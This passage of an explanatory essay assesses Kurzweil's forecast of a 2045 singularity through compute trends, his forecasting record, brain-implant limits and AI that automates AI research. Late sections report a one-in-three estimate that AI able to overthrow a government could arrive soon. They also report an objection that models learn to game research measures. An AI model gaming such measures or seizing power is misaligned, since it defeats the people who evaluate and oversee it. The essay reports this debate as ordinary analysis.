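At 49% a year, gains from cheaper chips alone would take until about 2057 to reach a millionfold. Software could make up the difference by contributing a further hundredfold gain by 2045, or about 22% a year, which is far below even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for recent years. Cheaper chips alone would be enough for a thousandfold gain between 2026 and 2045.

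So a millionfold increase in useful computation per dollar by 2045 is plausible. Kurzweil's forecast, however, is about intelligence.

### Whether more computation means more intelligence

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so "a million times more intelligent" has no precise meaning, and whether progress looks steady or explosive depends on the measure. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, while training compute has multiplied. If fivefold more compute brings 14 points, a millionfold increase would bring about 120, between five and six times the gap between GPT-4o and o3. This overstates the effect of compute, because some of the gains came from software. METR's time horizon, by contrast, has grown exponentially.

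Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that faster hardware is not enough, because someone has to write the software, and human-level software requires a scientific understanding of how the mind works. They expected progress toward that understanding to slow, an effect they called the "complexity brake", because each discovery about the brain reveals further complexity.

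Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as it looks. The genome contains the instructions for building the brain, and he estimated that they could be compressed to about 50 million bytes. He added that the neocortex repeats the same basic structure many times. He had already argued in his book that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, with the resolution of brain scans doubling every year.

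Language models did not depend on understanding the brain, so they have weakened Allen's argument about human-level AI, but they have not shown that Kurzweil's reply was right. The complexity brake still matters for the 2045 forecast because Kurzweil expects people to gain their extra intelligence through a direct link to the brain.

The economist John Quiggin focuses more on what people do with cheap computing. His October 2026 post, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", mostly reprints a review of Kurzweil's book that first appeared on the blog Crooked Timber as *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005). He argues that many problems may resemble weather forecasting, in which steady improvements require exponentially more computation. Exponential growth in computing would then produce only linear progress.

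Quiggin's main argument concerns the elasticity of demand, or how strongly people respond to a fall in price. If the price of computing halves and people more than double their use of it, computing takes a growing share of the economy, and its rapid progress spreads to the activities that use it. If their use less than doubles, that share shrinks, and computing becomes nearly free while the rest of the economy carries on as before. In 2005 he thought demand was slightly more elastic than it needed to be for computing's share to grow. He was unconvinced by Kurzweil but would not rule out a large acceleration.

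Quiggin's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) applied this argument to the AI boom. He found it somewhat more plausible that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. In that case, investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres. Chip sales so far suggest otherwise, because spending has soared as computing has become cheaper. But those sales reflect what companies expect to earn from AI, and Quiggin asks whether customers will pay enough to justify them.

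### Kurzweil's forecasting record

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, which gave him a score of 86%. He rated 17 partially correct and three wrong. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) repeats the 86% figure but notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied predictions about AI, organised the most systematic independent check of Kurzweil's predictions. He recruited volunteers through LessWrong to grade those in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on a five-point scale from true to false. Their verdicts on the 2009 predictions were split fairly evenly between true and false, and they rated more than half of the 2019 predictions plainly false. The volunteers had no stake in the result, but they had to interpret loosely worded claims, as Kurzweil did when he graded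 himself.

One of Kurzweil's economic forecasts is easier to check. In a 2001 essay on the law of accelerating returns, he argued that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil had also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but the 2008 financial crisis brought the deepest one since the Great Depression.

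In his 2024 book, Kurzweil answered that economic statistics miss most of the value of information technology. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than the $3.1 million computer he used as a student, but it adds only a few hundred dollars to measured output. FAI suggests the simpler explanation that each tenfold improvement in computing is worth less to people than the one before.

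## Connecting brains to the cloud in the 2030s

Kurzweil's 2045 forecast depends on the brain connections he expects in the 2030s.

### The neocortex as layers of pattern recognisers

Kurzweil told Fridman that the human neocortex contains 300 million modules. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he described each one as a group of about 100 neurons that learns to recognise a single pattern. In reading, low-level modules respond to strokes, the next level combines strokes into letters, and the level above combines letters into words. Signals also run downwards, so if a smudge hides one letter of a familiar word, the word-level module makes the module for that letter more likely to respond. Kurzweil thinks this process, repeated over many levels, produces nearly all human thought.

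On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil compared the brain's hierarchy of modules to a pyramid with a fairly small top level, where he would attach "brain extenders". Because that level is small, engineers would need to reach only a fraction of the brain. Extra modules would run in the cloud and exchange signals with the brain through the extenders. A person could have ten times as many modules, and eventually a million times as many.

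Neuroscientists accept parts of this model. The visual system works in stages, from edges to whole objects, with many connections running from later stages back to earlier ones. The neocortex has a similar layered structure throughout, which led the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle to propose in the 1970s that all of it performs the same basic operation.

It is more doubtful that the cortex is built from a standard module. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued in 2005 that the column, the best-known candidate for a repeating unit of cortex, has no demonstrated function. Kurzweil's numbers also imply 30 billion neurons in the human cortex, about twice as many as anatomists have counted. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that programs built on similar principles had often performed poorly. The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that recognising patterns explains perception but not emotion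 or imagination.

Kurzweil's plan depends on the small top level, which is the least well-supported part of the model. The areas that deal with abstract thought are spread across several lobes and occupy a large share of the human cortex, and nobody has found a compact top region that an engineer could connect to the cloud.

### The phone analogy

Kurzweil compares a connected brain to a phone that draws on the cloud, and he already counts the phone as an enhancement. He told Fridman that when he wrote his first book, his most important information tool was a roll of quarters for the library photocopier.

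Kurzweil's complaints about his phone were minor. He keeps putting it down, and then has to find it and turn it on. He wanted something that would listen to a conversation and supply a forgotten actress's name, and said this was almost possible already. An earpiece could do this without a brain implant.

The phone analogy is weakest on the connection itself. Engineers designed phones and networks to communicate using shared standards. The brain has no such standard, so an implant's software has to learn how each user's neurons behave. A phone also exchanges tens of millions of bits per second with the network, several million times the rate at which anyone has controlled a computer through an implant.

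### What brain implants can do

Kurzweil said the implants made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink lacked the bandwidth needed to connect brains to the cloud. He expected regulators to approve them anyway for people who cannot move or speak, and they are still intended for medical use. In *The Merge*, Vance profiles Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who is paralysed and moves a cursor by thought. Musk, like Kurzweil, hopes such devices will eventually join people with machines.

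Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 290,000 of Kurzweil's modules. The company reported 21 trial participants by January 2026. In 2024 it said Arbaugh had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse.

Speech implants record from brain areas that control the mouth and throat while the user tries to talk, and software turns the signals into words. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first recipient of its 421-electrode implant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used it to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. In October, the company received permission to recruit for the study across the United States.

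University teams have published the clearest measurements of speed. The table compares three of their results with ordinary speech and with typing speeds from large online tests.

| Method | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | About 160 | – |
| Typing on a computer | 52 | – |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | – |
| Implant on the brain's surface (UC San Francisco, 2023) | 78 | About 25% |
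| Implant in the cortex (Stanford, 2023) | 62 | About 24% |
| Implant in the cortex, free conversation (UC Davis, 2024) | 32 | About 2.5% |

The fastest implants in the table therefore beat a keyboard only with a high error rate, and the accurate one is slightly slower than typing on a phone. For someone who has lost their voice, 32 words a minute is an enormous gain, but a healthy person would be better off talking.

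More electrodes may not solve the problem. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in the journal *Neuron* that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in about a billion bits per second. They concluded that a telephone already carries information about as fast as a person can use it. If they are right, a faster connection to the brain would have little more information to transmit. Kurzweil could answer that his extra modules would raise the limit by doing part of the thinking, but the implant would then have to take part in the brain's internal processing, which no existing device does.

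### Writing information into the brain

All the speeds in the table are for reading signals out of the brain. Kurzweil's plan also requires writing information in, where progress has been much more limited. Cochlear implants restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve. Experimental implants in the cortex have given a paralysed man a sense of touch through a robotic arm and let a blind woman make out some letters from spots of light. These devices produce simple sensations by stimulating regions that neuroscientists have mapped well, but no device has written a fact or an idea into anyone's brain.

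One implant can now work in both directions. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes a stroke patient whose CorTec implant stimulated his brain to aid recovery and also let him control a computer. However, the stimulation did not convey information.

Safety is another obstacle to giving implants to healthy people. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews reports of neurological and wound complications around surgery, changes in the devices over time, and the loss of abilities that users had come to rely on. The patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu advises against treating any design as generally safe. Kurzweil himself told Fridman he probably wouldn't be the first to get an implant.

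Surgeons can place Synchron's implant without opening the skull, by threading it through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. But it has only 16 electrodes and picks up a much coarser signal than electrodes inside the brain. Caps worn on the scalp need no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal.

### Nanobots

Kurzweil expects nanobots to overcome the bandwidth problem by getting in among the neurons. He said they would only need to open a communication channel and would not have to be clever. He also raised the danger, often called "grey goo", of a nanobot that copies itself in the wild and consumes all living things.

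Researchers have made simple devices with some of the features Kurzweil wants. Folded DNA structures have delivered a clotting drug to tumours in mice. In 2025, teams in Pennsylvania and Michigan built programmable swimming robots about a fifth of a millimetre wide, much too large for the brain's smallest blood vessels. The closest match came the same year, when Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT attached tiny electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers used infrared light to make the devices stimulate nearby neurons. The devices did not record signals or send anything back.

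Several steps in Kurzweil's plan therefore have no working prototype:

- cell-sized devices that both read from and write to neurons in a human brain;
- a connection to the brain's most abstract levels that can exchange ideas as well as commands and sensations;
- modules in the cloud that work as part of a living person's neocortex;
- a way to install all this in healthy people and maintain it for decades.

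The field's timetable is also slow. According to Alexander, in mid-2026 the leading companies were moving from early studies to the larger trials that regulators require before approving a medical device. Kurzweil's forecast runs to the end of the 2030s, but he already considers the devices in those trials too slow.

### If AI gets there first

Kurzweil wanted the merger partly because, he said, "it would be hard for us to compete" with AI without a direct connection. He also said it "might be a negative scenario" if language models such as LaMDA or GPT-3 overcame their main problems while people remained unenhanced.

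Much of that scenario has now happened. Language models no longer have the weaknesses in mathematics and reasoning that he described, and no healthy person has become more intelligent through an implant. But Kurzweil also said that his phone had already made him much smarter. By that looser standard, a programmer who directs a team of AI agents is enhanced too. The main question is whether people will remain a necessary part of the combination, which owning a phone does not guarantee.

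He argued that they would, based on the history of work. He said machines had eliminated most of the jobs people did a century ago, yet a larger share of the population now worked, because the machines had made workers more capable. The chart he showed to support this plots income per person since 1774, not employment. The share of American adults in work rose in the second half of the twentieth century, largely because more women took paid jobs, but it peaked at nearly 65% in 2000 and was about 60% in 2025. An ageing population explains part of the fall. There is no sign of mass unemployment in these figures, but employment has not risen as steadily as he described.

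A 2025 study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tests Kurzweil's reasoning more directly. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tended to automate tasks, while employment held up where it mainly assisted workers. This supports his distinction between machines that enhance people and machines that compete with them, but it also shows that AI can do both at once.

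A 2026 survey of 101 people at OpenAI gives a clearer sign of AI substituting for workers. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best AI agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The question was hypothetical, and AI researchers are not typical workers, but they know these tools unusually well.

When Fridman asked whether this time would be different, Kurzweil agreed that this was the question and said the answer depended on how quickly people could merge with AI. His argument from history therefore depends on the merger, so it cannot be evidence that the merger will arrive in time. He compared access to the technology with access to mobile phones, which worked poorly and were expensive at first, then became cheap. Brain surgery is less likely to become cheap in the same way, because most of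 its cost is skilled labour.

### AI that does AI research

Kurzweil allows 16 years between human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. If AI takes over the work of improving AI, each generation would help build a better one, and the interval could be much shorter even without people merging with machines.

OpenAI has published evidence on how far this process has gone. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A November follow-up under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finished the research tasks that staff gave them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

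| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the improvement could reflect better choices of task. The results also qualify the September announcement, because OpenAI's definition of an intern included work that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and agents still failed to finish most single-day tasks unaided.

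However, AI already seems to be speeding up research. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, although it had no controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence. If all progress were 1.9 times as fast, Kurzweil's 16 years would shrink to about eight and a half.

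The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a much larger effect. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, which is almost the same as Kurzweil's date for AGI. Unlike Kurzweil, Patel expects AI to then quickly surpass people in everything. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, goes further in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), giving a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year.

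Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, offers many results that a computer can check, such as a model's error in predicting unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods developed for one purpose also tend to work for others. Engineers invented the Transformer for translation, and it now underlies models that write programs and prove theorems. An AI that was good only at AI research could therefore produce successors that were good at nearly everything.

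The machine-learning researcher Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure is most of the work, because models learn to score well without acquiring the ability the measure was meant to capture. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers with a list of measures he thinks are hard to game. He also concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot edit his videos.

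Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that AI would progress more slowly in a November 2026 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil doubted that better software alone could drive explosive progress. That would require AI to keep finding large improvements, with roughly fixed computing power and real-world data, for long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. He thought the evidence was too thin to make this likely. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's probability of AI better than any human expert before 2029 as about 20%, and Kokotajlo's as over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

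Bottlenecks limit how much agents can speed up research. Suppose a research project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for experiments to run. If agents write the code ten times as fast, the project takes 55% of its former time, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Even faster agents could never more than double the project's speed. The OpenAI survey suggests that computing power is already scarcer than staff, since the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents but only 30% of its computing power.

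Research judgement may be another bottleneck. OpenAI staff complained about their agents' judgement, and in September people still set the company's priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. That may be changing. Staff credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

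The slower course would leave more time for a merger but would not bring one about. If full automation came in 2040, Kurzweil's brain connections would have to work and spread widely within 14 years. Faster AI might speed up their design, and he told Fridman that simulations would eventually cut medical testing to a few days. His example was Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, which took two days to design and ten months to test, though the design built on years of earlier coronavirus research. A brain implant meant to last for decades would need much longer testing, unless simulations of the human brain and body became good enough to replace patients in trials.
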